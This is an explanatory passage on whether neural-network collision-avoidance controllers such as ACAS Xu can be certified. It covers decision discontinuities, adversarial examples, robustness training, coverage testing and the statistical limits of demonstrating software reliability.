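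Lamport (1984), in *Buridan's Principle*, shows that adding climbs and descents does not help an aeroplane that has to pass a balloon. His argument uses a rectangle of starting positions, large enough that an aeroplane starting on its right edge passes to the right of the balloon, one starting on its top edge passes above it, and so on. The points where these aeroplanes pass the balloon form a closed loop around it. If the steering is continuous, shrinking the rectangle to a single point also shrinks the loop to a point, and the loop has to cross the balloon on the way. Some starting position inside the rectangle therefore leads to a collision.

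A fixed rule such as "always pass on the right" would avoid an abrupt change, but it gives the wrong decision in some cases. Lamport objects that no driver would follow it for a tree at the right-hand edge of the road. An aircraft that followed it would cut across the path of an intruder already well clear on its right. Designers can favour right turns, but this only moves the point where the decision switches from right to left. A driver can also slow down and stop before the tree, which an aeroplane cannot do.

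### Choosing within a fixed time

Lamport's general claim, Buridan's Principle, is that no mechanism can be guaranteed to make a discrete choice from a continuous input within a fixed time. It is named after the medieval philosopher Jean Buridan, whose name is attached to the story of a donkey that starves halfway between two bales of hay. Suppose the bales are at positions 0 and 1 and the donkey starts at x, somewhere between them. If its position after a given time is a continuous function of x, some starting points will leave it short of both bales, however long that time is.

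Lamport argues that the usual suggestion, a third option such as stopping when undecided, leaves the same problem, because the donkey or driver must then decide whether it is undecided. Random noise doesn't solve it either. Vibration makes it practically impossible to balance a ball on a knife edge on purpose, but if the ball lands there at random, vibration is as likely to keep it up as to knock it off.

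The principle applies to computers too, because a real circuit can only approximate a jump. If a circuit reads a signal while it is changing from 0 to 5 volts, it may pass on 2.5 volts, which some components will treat as a 0 and others as a 1. Engineers allow the circuit more time to decide, because in a well-designed circuit the probability that it is still undecided falls exponentially with time. Lamport mentions circuits that normally decide within a microsecond but can take milliseconds when the input is chosen to delay them. A collision-avoidance system that issues one advisory per second has far more time. Once the sensor readings are stored as digits, comparing two scores always finishes. Buridan's Principle is therefore no reason to prefer written rules or a table to a network.

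Even logic that switches abruptly may alternate between strong right and strong left if sensor noise places the intruder slightly to the left one second and slightly to the right the next. Each 3-degree turn then cancels the previous one, so the ownship flies roughly straight on, as it would with the smooth blend. A collision-avoidance system therefore has to switch abruptly and then keep the same advisory.

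### Ordinary software is discontinuous too

The computer scientist David Parnas resigned in June 1985 from a panel advising the US government on computing for missile defence. In the essays he submitted with his resignation, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), he traced the unreliability of software to a lack of continuity. Traditional engineering relies on systems described by continuous functions. He wrote that these can contain "no hidden surprises", because small changes in input cause correspondingly small changes in output. Older switching systems were discontinuous, but they had so few states that engineers could test them all. Computer hardware has many states, but it consists of many copies of small circuits that engineers can test exhaustively. Software has a huge number of states and little repetition, so neither approach works.

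Engineers therefore cannot interpolate between software test results. A beam that carries 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes will also carry 15, but a program that is correct for inputs of 10 and 20 may contain a faulty special case for 15. Parnas, van Schouwen and Kwan (1990), in *Evaluation of safety-critical software*, used this difference between digital systems and physical structures to argue that software needs a different kind of evaluation. Jackson (2009), in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, wrote that because software is not continuous, a successful test for one input gives no information about the response to a similar one.

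A continuous function can still change sharply over a small range of inputs if it is steep enough, so engineers need a limit on its steepness. A branch in a program also doesn't always produce a jump. For example, a program that computes a number's absolute value branches at zero, but both branches give the same answer there.

Taken literally, Parnas's argument even favours networks. If there is a known limit on how steeply a network's scores can change, a single test covers every input within the guaranteed distance described earlier. That distance may be only a few inches, but when Jackson's tester tries an unknown program, each test covers only one input.

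### What engineers can do with a written switch

Jackson's tester sees only inputs and outputs, but testers of written code can also read the code, which changes what a test can establish. The TCAS fragment described earlier sets a flag if two vertical distances both fall below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 600 feet. A tester would try 599 feet for both values, which should set the flag, and then raise one value at a time to 601, which should leave it unset. Tests at exactly 600 would reveal whether the programmer wrote "at or below" by mistake.

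This is boundary-value testing, and it works because errors in a comparison show up at its threshold. The tests are strong evidence about millions of untried combinations only because anyone reading the code can see that the fragment does nothing else with the two numbers.

Once engineers know where a switch is, they can also stop it from flickering by adding hysteresis, which means using a different threshold for each direction. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 does not keep switching at 20. In the earlier left-right example, where the advisory changed at x = 0.5, the logic could change from left to right only above 0.52 and back to left only below 0.48. If sensor noise never exceeds 0.01, the advisory cannot alternate while the true value of x stays constant. The advisory still jumps, and between the two thresholds it depends on the previous advisory, so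 testers have to try each value there with both previous advisories.

ACAS X gets a similar effect by penalising reversals and by including the previous advisory among its inputs. The networks learned this behaviour from the table. But in the design with 45 networks, separate networks handle each previous advisory, so the gap between the two thresholds depends on the combined outputs of separately trained networks rather than on a value an engineer sets.

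For a small program, people can write down every condition that switches the output. The Darlington nuclear station in Ontario came on line in 1990 with software alone deciding when to trip its safety shutdown systems. According to Kelly's talk *Parnas Tables*, the code had 7,000 lines of Fortran and 13,000 of Pascal. In 1985 Parnas had judged mathematical logic far from able to handle even small software systems, but after the regulator raised concerns in 1987, staff verified Darlington's software with a method he had developed. Its tables set out the conditions for each output, so reviewers can check that the conditions cover every case and never overlap.

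Written code can switch abruptly for a reason that is clear but wrong. Jackson describes an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in 1993. To prevent reverse thrust in the air, its software allowed reverse thrust only if it received pulses from turning wheels. The aircraft aquaplaned on the wet runway, so the wheels did not turn, and it ran off the end. The programmers had implemented their requirement correctly, but the requirement treated "the wheels are turning" as equivalent to "the aircraft is on the ground". Jackson thinks engineers might have caught the error if they had stated the requirement in terms of being on the ground. Even as it was, a reviewer could at least have questioned the assumption before the accident, because it was written down.

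### The table's boundaries, which nobody drew

The ACAS X table is a harder test for this defence of written logic. Its designers chose a model and a list of penalties, and optimisation then determined where the advice switches from "strong left" to "strong right". If networks were objectionable only because no person drew their boundaries, the table would be just as objectionable.

But a computer can list the boundaries where the table's advisory changes. For any exact situation, the system uses the scores of the nearest grid point, so the advisory can change only where two grid cells meet. With 120 million states and six numerical inputs besides the previous advisory, there are at most 720 million pairs of neighbouring cells to compare, which is easy for a computer but far too many for a person to read. No region with a single advisory can be smaller than a cell, so there can't be a small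 region of wrong advisories between the grid points that a check of those points would miss.

Each boundary can also be explained by a calculation. An engineer can look up the expected costs of left and right at a given state and trace them to the probabilities and penalties that produced them. The model may be wrong, as the requirement was at Warsaw, but people can examine it. The list of boundaries is less complete for the working system, which averages the scores of several possible intruder positions and so creates boundaries that are not in the table.

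The table is easy to list because it is built on a grid, but the grid also makes it less accurate. When Julian and colleagues plotted the advisories in 2016, the table's regions had choppy edges, while the network's were smooth. In one simulated encounter, both systems advised a left turn, but the network advised it slightly earlier. The aircraft following the network passed safely in front of the intruder. The aircraft following the table could not get clear, reversed its turn too late to pass behind the intruder, and ended in a near mid-air collision.

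Across all simulated encounters, the network had a lower rate of near mid-air collisions than the original table, even though it issued alerts in slightly fewer encounters (53% compared with 55%). One of the compressed tables in the same study lowered the collision rate almost as much, but it issued alerts in 65% of encounters. For these encounters, smooth interpolation was better than the coarse grid.

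The plots are weaker evidence about the boundaries as a whole, since each shows only a two-dimensional slice of the seven-input space. The network's best advisory seldom differed from the table's, but the order of the best two differed in almost 24% of states. The second-best advisory is often the one that takes over across a boundary, so the network may switch to a different advisory than the table does, even from a state where the two agree. Engineers could find such differences at the grid points by comparing scores, but the table has no additional scores between those points to compare with.

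### Large programs and the claim that survives

The defence of written logic is much weaker for very large programs. Twenty independent yes-or-no branches allow more than a million combinations. Parnas advised dividing software into small modules that people can analyse completely, but he added that even well-structured systems surprise their makers, because nobody can grasp all the ways the modules interact. Three decades later, *Applications with demanding safety requirements* (2016), a blog post on systems such as the control software of self-driving cars, reported that the best proof methods were highly effective for small components but could not yet deal with large, complex applications. Someone could in principle have listed every branch in the 300,000 lines of driving code that Tesla discarded, but perhaps nobody could have said what the branches did together.

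By the same standard, a network is quite a short program, since each ReLU node acts as a branch and an ACAS Xu prototype has only 300 of them. Listing the nodes is easy but explains little, because the scores do not jump when a node switches and no single node represents a reason to turn. The decision depends on which combination of nodes is passing values on. For any one combination, each score is a weighted sum of the inputs and the decision boundary is made of flat pieces, but a different combination can give different pieces. Katz and colleagues note that a network with n such nodes can require 2ⁿ cases in the worst case, which for 300 nodes is about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Many of these combinations can never occur, but finding out which ones takes a separate calculation.

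Abrupt switches between decisions therefore count against a network only if people cannot list, explain or bound them. Engineers can do all three for a TCAS threshold. For the ACAS X table, a computer can list the switches, the cost model explains them, and the grid limits how small a region can be. For a trained network, nobody has a list of the decision boundary's pieces or a reason for each. Unless someone calculates a limit, nobody knows how many misplaced regions there are or how large they may be. A sufficiently tangled program can have the same defects, and an authority could refuse to certify it on the same grounds.

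## Why trained networks change their output in unexpected places

Researchers have known since 2013 that a network can misclassify inputs very close to ones it gets right, but they still disagree about the cause. Szegedy and colleagues took photographs that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong class for each, and had a computer search for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network pick that class. They succeeded with every image they tried, and the changes were almost invisible. One network classified a series of unrelated photographs as ostriches after they were altered. Researchers call an altered input an adversarial example if the network now gets it wrong even though the correct answer is still the same.

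Adversarial examples also transfer between networks. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 images of handwritten digits into two halves and trained a network on each. They then altered test images to make the first network misclassify them. The second network misclassified 43% of these altered images. It misclassified only 2.7% of images with random noise of the same size. A good explanation of adversarial examples has to account for both the transfer and the weak effect of noise.

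### Training leaves the function free between examples

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average error on a list of examples. The formula for that error contains the network's outputs at the examples and nowhere else. Suppose a network with one input x gives the right answer at its two training examples, x = 0.2 and x = 0.4. Three extra ReLU nodes can add this function to its score:

s(x) = ReLU(100(x − 0.29)) − 2 · ReLU(100(x − 0.30)) + ReLU(100(x − 0.31))

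The spike reaches 1 at x = 0.30 and is zero below 0.29 and above 0.31. The training error is the same with or without the spike, so reducing that error would not lead the procedure to remove it.

Adding training examples closes the gaps between them only when the network has few inputs. An image in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. Covering every combination of just two brightness levels per pixel would take 2⁷⁸⁴ images, a number with 237 digits. In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) conclude that a specification for a learned system has to cover the data and the learning process as well as the code.

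Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how much of the space of possible images a network assigns to a class even though no person would. They adjusted random noise until the network was more than 90% confident that it showed, for example, a cat. For an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each, the results still looked like noise. The noise images assigned to one class varied in about 3,060 independent directions, whereas real photographs of one class vary in about 10. The region for "cat" therefore fills so much of the space that almost any image is close to it. Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had smaller regions, although even in the most robust network, the images in a class varied in about 250 directions. This is a correlation,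 and either property could cause the other.

The main difficulty for this account is that adversarial examples transfer between networks. If the outputs between training examples were arbitrary, two networks trained on different images should fail in different places. Salvatore and colleagues also cite earlier work that found adversarial examples among realistic images, not only far from any training data.

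### Many tiny changes add up

Early explanations blamed the irregularity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too close to linear. A linear score multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size w, and each input moves by ε in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by

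n · w · ε

Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n = 10,000 inputs, with weights of size w = 0.01. If every input changes by ε = 0.01 in the direction that raises the score, each adds only 0.0001, but together they add 1. If each change goes up or down at random, most of them cancel, and the score typically moves by √n · w · ε, or 0.01. The first kind of change is a hundred times as effective as noise of the same size, which explains why a search finds adversarial examples easily and noise rarely does.

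Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with a single-step attack that moves every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the slope of the network's error at that image. On handwritten digits, they changed each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which leaves the digits readable. A network with hidden layers then misclassified 89.4% of the images. A simple classifier without hidden layers misclassified 99.9%, so the problem does not require depth.

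But a ReLU network is linear only as long as the same nodes stay active. Salvatore and colleagues note that attacks work better when they take many small steps and recalculate the direction after each one. If the score were truly linear, the direction would never change and the extra steps would not help. Adding up tiny changes also cannot explain an example that Kwiatkowska and Zhang, in *When to Trust AI*, reproduce from earlier work. Turning a single pixel of a dashboard photograph green made a network classify a red traffic light as green. They call the example arguably artificial, but it could happen only if the score changed steeply with one particular input.

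### Networks use patterns that people do not see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that the misleading changes carry real information. They define a feature as any number calculated from the input. If the correct label y is either +1 or −1, a feature f is useful when y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every x. Training rewards accuracy, so a network will rely on useful features even if they are not robust or a person cannot see them.

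The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used deliberately wrong labels. Researchers invisibly altered each photograph in the CIFAR-10 training set until an ordinary network classified it as a randomly chosen wrong class, then labelled it as that class. A photograph of a dog, for example, might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these photographs, which a person would see only as mislabelled. The new network classified 63.3% of ordinary, unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes. In a harder version, every class always received the same wrong label, so everything visible pointed to the wrong answer, and the network still reached 43.7%. The alterations must therefore have contained information that helps classify ordinary photographs.

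This account explains transfer well, because networks trained on different photographs of the same things can find the same faint patterns. Later work suggests that such patterns are common and can do harm without an attacker. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports them in medical data. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test photographs on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and traces the standard networks' mistakes to non-robust features. These mistakes are more worrying for certification than attacks are, because they can happen in normal operation.

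Ilyas and colleagues mention that some adversarial examples don't fit their explanation, such as those Preetum Nakkiran constructed, from which a new network can't learn anything useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also objects that the patterns Ilyas and colleagues describe help networks trained on labelled examples but not networks trained in other ways, so they may be shortcuts specific to one training method.

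Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that a network's output may also change unexpectedly because its features share nodes. Sharing lets the network represent more features than it has nodes, but a small disturbance of one feature may then affect others. In toy models, changing either the amount of sharing or the robustness changed the other. In a full-sized image network, they showed only that changing the robustness changed the sharing.

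### Smooth fitting may need a much larger network

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a network can be too small to fit its data smoothly. Let n be the number of training examples, d the number of inputs and p the number of parameters, meaning weights and biases. Let σ² be the noise level, the part of the variation in the correct outputs that the inputs cannot predict. If the network's average squared error on the examples is below σ² by at least ε, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant, its greatest steepness, is at least about

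(ε / σ) · √(n · d / p)

leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. The result has three assumptions:

- The outputs depend smoothly on the parameters, and no parameter is extremely large.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of sources that do. Isoperimetry means that any function of limited steepness has almost the same value at nearly all inputs, increasingly so as d grows.
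- The noise level is above zero.

The proof uses a counting argument. Suppose the labels are random, and take one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L. Because of isoperimetry, the function can hardly give +1 to half the inputs and −1 to the other half, and the probability that it fits all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). With p parameters there are roughly e^p noticeably different functions. One of them is likely to fit only if p is at least nd/L², so L ≥ √(nd/p). A network with as many parameters as examples therefore needs an L of order √d to fit the labels, and it needs about n · d parameters to keep L from growing with d.

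Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with earlier experiments on handwritten digits, but called the comparison highly speculative. In those experiments, networks trained for robustness improved sharply at about 200,000 parameters and were still improving at 3 million. Under the law, a robust network would need 1 to 10 million parameters if the images really vary in only 15 to 150 directions. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they estimated that it would need 10 to 100 billion. The networks that researchers had trained for robustness by then had at most 1 billion.

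Real data may not satisfy isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that without it, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough for a smooth fit. The law also gives only a minimum size. A large network can fit the data smoothly, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will produce a smooth fit.

### A stable network may exist that training does not find

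Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, consider a fixed architecture, meaning a fixed number of layers and of ReLU nodes in each. For any number of inputs from two upwards, they construct infinitely many classification tasks on which the following holds with high probability:

1. Some network with this architecture classifies every training and test example correctly.
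2. Every network with this architecture goes wrong within a tiny distance of some of those examples. One can choose the distance in advance, as small as one likes, and the harmful change affects at most two inputs.
3. A network of a different size, which depends on the data, is correct at every example and in a small neighbourhood around it.

Adversarial training, described in the next part, cannot help on these tasks, because the second point applies to every network with the chosen architecture. More data does not help either. The proof uses a feature that correlates with the correct answer but is unstable, much like those Ilyas and colleagues describe.

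The theorem proves that such tasks exist, and does not place photographs or aircraft encounters among them. Its conditions are also far from practice. The number of examples must be at least

C · [(N₁ + 1) · (N₂ + 1) · …]^(3/2)

where N₁, N₂ and so on are the numbers of nodes in the hidden layers and C is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. For just two layers of 4,096 nodes, this is 69 billion times C. And the neighbourhood in which the stable network is sure to be correct shrinks with the fourth power of the number of examples, so ten times as much data makes it 10,000 times smaller. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that curing instability would require a change of method, such as letting the size of the network depend on the data. They do not claim that a cure is impossible.

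### What changes to training can achieve

The most common remedy is adversarial training. At each step, a search looks for the worst small change to a training example, and the procedure then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered version. In symbols, training tries to find the weights that minimise

the average over all examples of max { error at x + δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on adversarial examples reduced the error rate under their one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise instead left it at 86% or more. But Brau and colleagues point out that adversarial training gives no guarantee, because its search finds the worst change only approximately. Measured accuracy under attack is also only an upper limit on the true figure, since a better attack may be found later.

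*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 network classifies 93.6% of unaltered photographs correctly, and 75.28% when an attack may change each pixel value by up to 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. The best ordinary network classifies 99.5% of unaltered photographs correctly, so the robust one makes about 13 times as many mistakes on them. Part of this difference comes from the design of the networks. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, adversarially trained networks were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered photographs, depending on the benchmark. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that accuracy falls because a network that has to ignore fragile patterns loses the useful information in them.

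Larger networks and more data will probably not close the gap completely. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) predict that accuracy under this attack will level off near 90%. From a small test, they estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some of the altered images no longer match their labels.

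Certified training replaces the search with a calculation that covers every permitted change. Its basic form, interval bound propagation, calculates the lowest and highest values each node can take. The earlier example node, with weights 2 and 3 and a bias of −0.1, had a total of 0.3 for inputs of 0.5 and −0.2. If each input may vary by 0.01, the total can vary by 0.02 + 0.03, so it lies between 0.25 and 0.35. The calculation carries these ranges through each layer, and training favors weights that give the correct class the highest score even in the worst case. A decision that passes this check cannot change anywhere in the permitted range. However, the ranges are wider than necessary because the calculation assumes that each node can reach its extreme independently of the others.

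*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) compares the current methods and finds that none is best in every case. Plain interval bound propagation and a close variant gave the strongest guarantees among networks with high accuracy on unaltered images. Two newer methods, SABR and MTL-IBP, did better where the priority was certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the decision is both correct and provably stable. Among the best networks, those with higher certified accuracy were less accurate on unaltered images.

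Lipschitz-bounded networks are designed to limit how sharply their output can change as the input changes. Szegedy and colleagues calculated such a limit for each of the eight weighted layers in the network that labelled altered images as ostriches, and the product of those limits is about 790,000. Designers can instead restrict each layer to operations that never increase Euclidean distances, such as rotations, so that the product is 1. The network's classification is then guaranteed to stay the same if the input moves by less than the gap between the two highest scores divided by √2, a distance that can be calculated from a single run of the network. Training has to make these gaps wide, because limiting how sharply the output changes guarantees very little when the gaps are narrow.

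For years Lipschitz-bounded networks were small, mostly with no more than 32 million parameters, and performed poorly on large collections of photographs. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built versions with 1 to 2 billion parameters and found that certified accuracy kept rising with size, which fits Bubeck and Sellke's law. On ImageNet, their certified accuracy at a Euclidean distance of 1 was up to 8 percentage points higher than that of earlier versions. In an image of 150,528 values, that distance allows a change of 0.0026 to every value, less than one of the 255 steps in ordinary digital brightness, or a change to one colour value of one pixel from zero to its maximum.

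Randomised smoothing works with any network. It adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and takes a majority vote. A wider majority guarantees that the result will stay the same for larger changes to the input. Because the vote covers only a sample of the possible noisy copies, the guarantee holds with a chosen probability, and a higher probability takes more runs. More noise can extend the guarantee to larger changes, but it also hides detail the network needs to classify the image correctly. Brau and colleagues consider the computation required a serious obstacle to using the method.

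### A five-input controller compared with an image network

Almost all of this evidence comes from image networks, and an ACAS Xu prototype differs from them in nearly every respect that the explanations depend on. The lookup table has 120 million states split among 45 networks, so each network has about 2.7 million examples.

| | One ACAS Xu prototype network | ImageNet classifier |
|---|---|---|
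| Inputs | 5 | 150,528 |
| Training examples | about 2.7 million | about 14 million |
| Parameters | about 13,000 | 100 million to 1 billion |
| Examples per parameter | about 200 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| Effect of aligned changes, compared with random ones | 2.2 times | 388 times |

Training leaves both networks some freedom in their output between examples, but it leaves the controller much less. The controller's examples form a grid with an average of 19 values per input, and its 13,000 parameters are too few to produce a separate spike in each of the millions of gaps. Its errors at the grid points suggest that the network is too small to reproduce every score in the table. Spikes are still possible between the points, where the table has no scores to check them against.

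Tiny changes that add up across many inputs matter a great deal for images, but hardly at all when there are only five inputs. To move a linear score by 1 with changes of 0.01, a five-input controller would need weights of 20, which would make the score steep in each input. Hidden patterns are also an unlikely cause, because the table was computed from those same five numbers, which have no background or texture that could contain a faint pattern. The law of robustness doesn't apply because the table has no noise: it gives exactly one score for each state and advisory. The instability theorem would require about 2 × 10¹⁵ × C examples for six layers of 50 nodes.

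For the controller, the more likely causes are those seen in the 2018 networks and the simulations: near-ties between advisories, abrupt penalties, and jumps in how the system encodes the encounter or selects a network. None of these requires thousands of inputs. A camera network that feeds a controller can have both kinds of problem.

Adversarial training assumes that the correct answer stays the same within the permitted distance. This is usually true of a photograph, but the ACAS Xu table often changes its advisory from one grid point to the next, and training would then assign two different advisories to the same input. Smoothing is more practical for a controller than for an image network because each run takes little computation. ACAS Xu already does something similar when it averages scores over several possible positions of the intruder, but averaging over a few positions does not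 give the same guarantee as a vote over many runs.

A Lipschitz bound may suit the controller best, because the table shows how steep the scores need to be. Engineers could divide the difference in score between each pair of neighbouring grid points by the distance between the points, and use the largest result as the limit. The abrupt penalty would make that limit very high unless they first removed the penalty from the training data, as Julian and colleagues did for a different reason. Photographs have no such table from which to calculate a limit.

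## What testing can and cannot show about a network

An authority has to judge the finished network, however it was trained. For airborne software, it relies heavily on tests to support approval. Structural coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised, and statistical testing estimates how often the program will fail in use. Structural coverage is almost useless for a network, and statistical testing is no easier than it was for hand-written code.

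### Structural coverage in written code

Under DO-178C, developers write tests from the requirements and then measure which parts of the code those tests exercised. At level A, they must achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). A decision is a complete yes-or-no expression in the code, and its conditions are the simple yes-or-no parts. The tests must show that each condition can change the decision's result on its own. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains that aviation relies on such measures partly because the statistical methods that work for physical devices do not work for software.

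Four tests are enough for the decision "(A and B) or C":

| Test | A | B | C | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | true |
| 2 | false | true | false | false |
| 3 | true | false | false | false |
| 4 | true | false | true | true |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A and have different results, so A affects the result on its own. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. Three tests would be too few because they form only three pairs. If one pair differs only in A and another only in B, the third differs in both, so no pair isolates C. LDRA, which sells testing tools, gives the minimum as n + 1 tests for n conditions. Ten conditions therefore need at least 11 tests, compared with 1,024 to cover every combination.

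These tests catch many ordinary mistakes. If the programmer typed "or" instead of "and", test 2 gives true instead of false. If the programmer forgot B, test 3 fails. Coverage can also expose code that no requirement calls for. If a leftover maintenance mode turns the decision into "(A and B) or C or D", tests written from the requirements never switch D on, so coverage stays incomplete until someone explains what D is for.

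MC/DC can still miss a fault. The wrong expression "A and (B or C)" passes all four tests, even though they also achieve full MC/DC of it. It gives the wrong result only when A is false and C is true. But a reviewer who compares the expression with the requirement has a good chance of noticing the misplaced brackets.

### One test runs all of a network's code

The program for a network is a short loop that multiplies, adds and applies ReLU. Every input goes through the whole loop, so a single test can reach 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. The weights hold what the network has learned, and the loop would be the same even if every weight were wrong.

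One could instead count each ReLU node as a branch. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017) concludes that MC/DC then becomes intractable, because the number of possible branch combinations grows exponentially with the number of nodes. Taken literally, though, MC/DC only requires tests that switch each node on at least once and off at least once, because a ReLU node has only one condition. Testing every combination is impossible in practice. An ACAS Xu prototype has 2³⁰⁰ possible on/off patterns, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need more than 10⁷³ years.

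Even one test for every pattern would not be enough, because the advisory can also change within a single pattern.

### Neuron coverage and its successors

Researchers have looked for measures between these extremes. The best known is neuron coverage, introduced in 2017 with a tool called DeepXplore. It is the share of nodes whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. High coverage turned out to be too easy to achieve. According to *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019), about 25 random inputs bring neuron coverage close to 100%, yet further tests still find wrong behaviour.

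Later measures are stricter. One divides the range of each node's output into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) adapts MC/DC by treating a node in one layer as a condition and a node in the next layer as a decision. In the version called sign-sign coverage, testers look for two inputs such that changing from one to the other switches both nodes but no other node in the first node's layer. The hidden layers of one ACAS Xu prototype contain 12,500 such pairs of nodes, so a full test set would be large but not impossible.

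More tests are useful only if they find more faults, and the evidence that they do is poor. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) compared 200 sets of 1,000 test images for one image network. Sets with higher sign-sign coverage tended to contain a smaller share of adversarial examples (correlation −0.54). *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several coverage measures with the number of faults that test sets revealed, and concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection.

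*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines the same question for language models and calls coverage measures "largely a placebo" for finding adversarial errors. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with harmless noise, so the measures mostly responded to an input being new. They were better at measuring variety, tracking how widely the test inputs were spread in 26 of 33 configurations and how evenly those inputs covered the categories in 30.

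*Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) suggests why coverage testing is less informative for networks than for written code. Coverage testing divides the inputs into compartments and samples each one, which works if the outputs within a compartment are either mostly right or mostly wrong. This is often true of written code, because inputs in the same compartment follow the same path through the instructions. But a network has adversarial examples throughout its compartments, so one correct output is little evidence that the network handles the rest of that compartment correctly.

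Much of this research uses images or text and counts adversarial examples as the faults, so some coverage measure might still work for a five-input controller. *NPC* (2022), for example, proposes counting paths through a simplified graph of the network's decisions. But an authority would first need evidence that high coverage is associated with few dangerous advisories.

### Three billion hours without a failure

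Statistical testing ignores the inside of the program. A network can have a failure rate even if it always responds to the same input in the same way. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli explained that the randomness in a program's failures comes from its surroundings, which supply the inputs. The failure rate therefore depends on both the program and its operating distribution, which is how often each input occurs in service.

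Suppose failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is

P(no failure in T hours) = e^(−λT)

To support a claim that the rate is below one in a billion with 95% confidence, testers need a T so long that a system with exactly that rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing. So e^(−λT) = 0.05, which gives T = ln(20) / λ, or roughly 3 / λ. For λ = 10⁻⁹ this is about 3 billion hours, and a single failure in that time would mean starting again with a longer test. The same calculation for the other failure-rate targets in aviation gives:

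| Tolerable rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one system running continuously |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,420 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

Tests alone can therefore support the weakest target, and they can support the second if a few dozen systems are tested. Testing for the strictest target would require running 1,000 systems for 342 years.

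The target of one failure per billion hours is defensible. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one failure over 30 years.

Butler and Finelli also examined one of the usual shortcuts, which is to plot how the failure rate falls as engineers remove bugs and then extend the curve. In one experimental program, removing six bugs reduced the failure probability per input from 98% to 0.08%. If that trend continued, the program would meet a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights after engineers removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

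Another shortcut is to let three separately written programs vote. If each fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, and runs once a second, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, the probability of failure in an hour could be from zero to about 1%. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of a program, different versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Separately trained networks may have the same weakness, since adversarial examples made for one often cause errors in another.

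Littlewood and Strigini reached the same limit by asking how confident an observer should be after a perfect test. For an observer who starts with no opinion, the probability of a further s hours without failure after t failure-free hours is

t / (t + s)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and about one chance in a million of running for a billion. An observer can be strongly confident after a test of feasible length only if they were strongly confident before it. A good record for the development method helps only a little. If all ten earlier products of a method succeeded, the same kind of calculation gives the next one an 11/12 probability of success.

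These results apply to all software, and DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's reason: the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, disagrees in part. He argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case and may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow the standard. But he thinks quantifying reliability is unlikely to be practical for every system.

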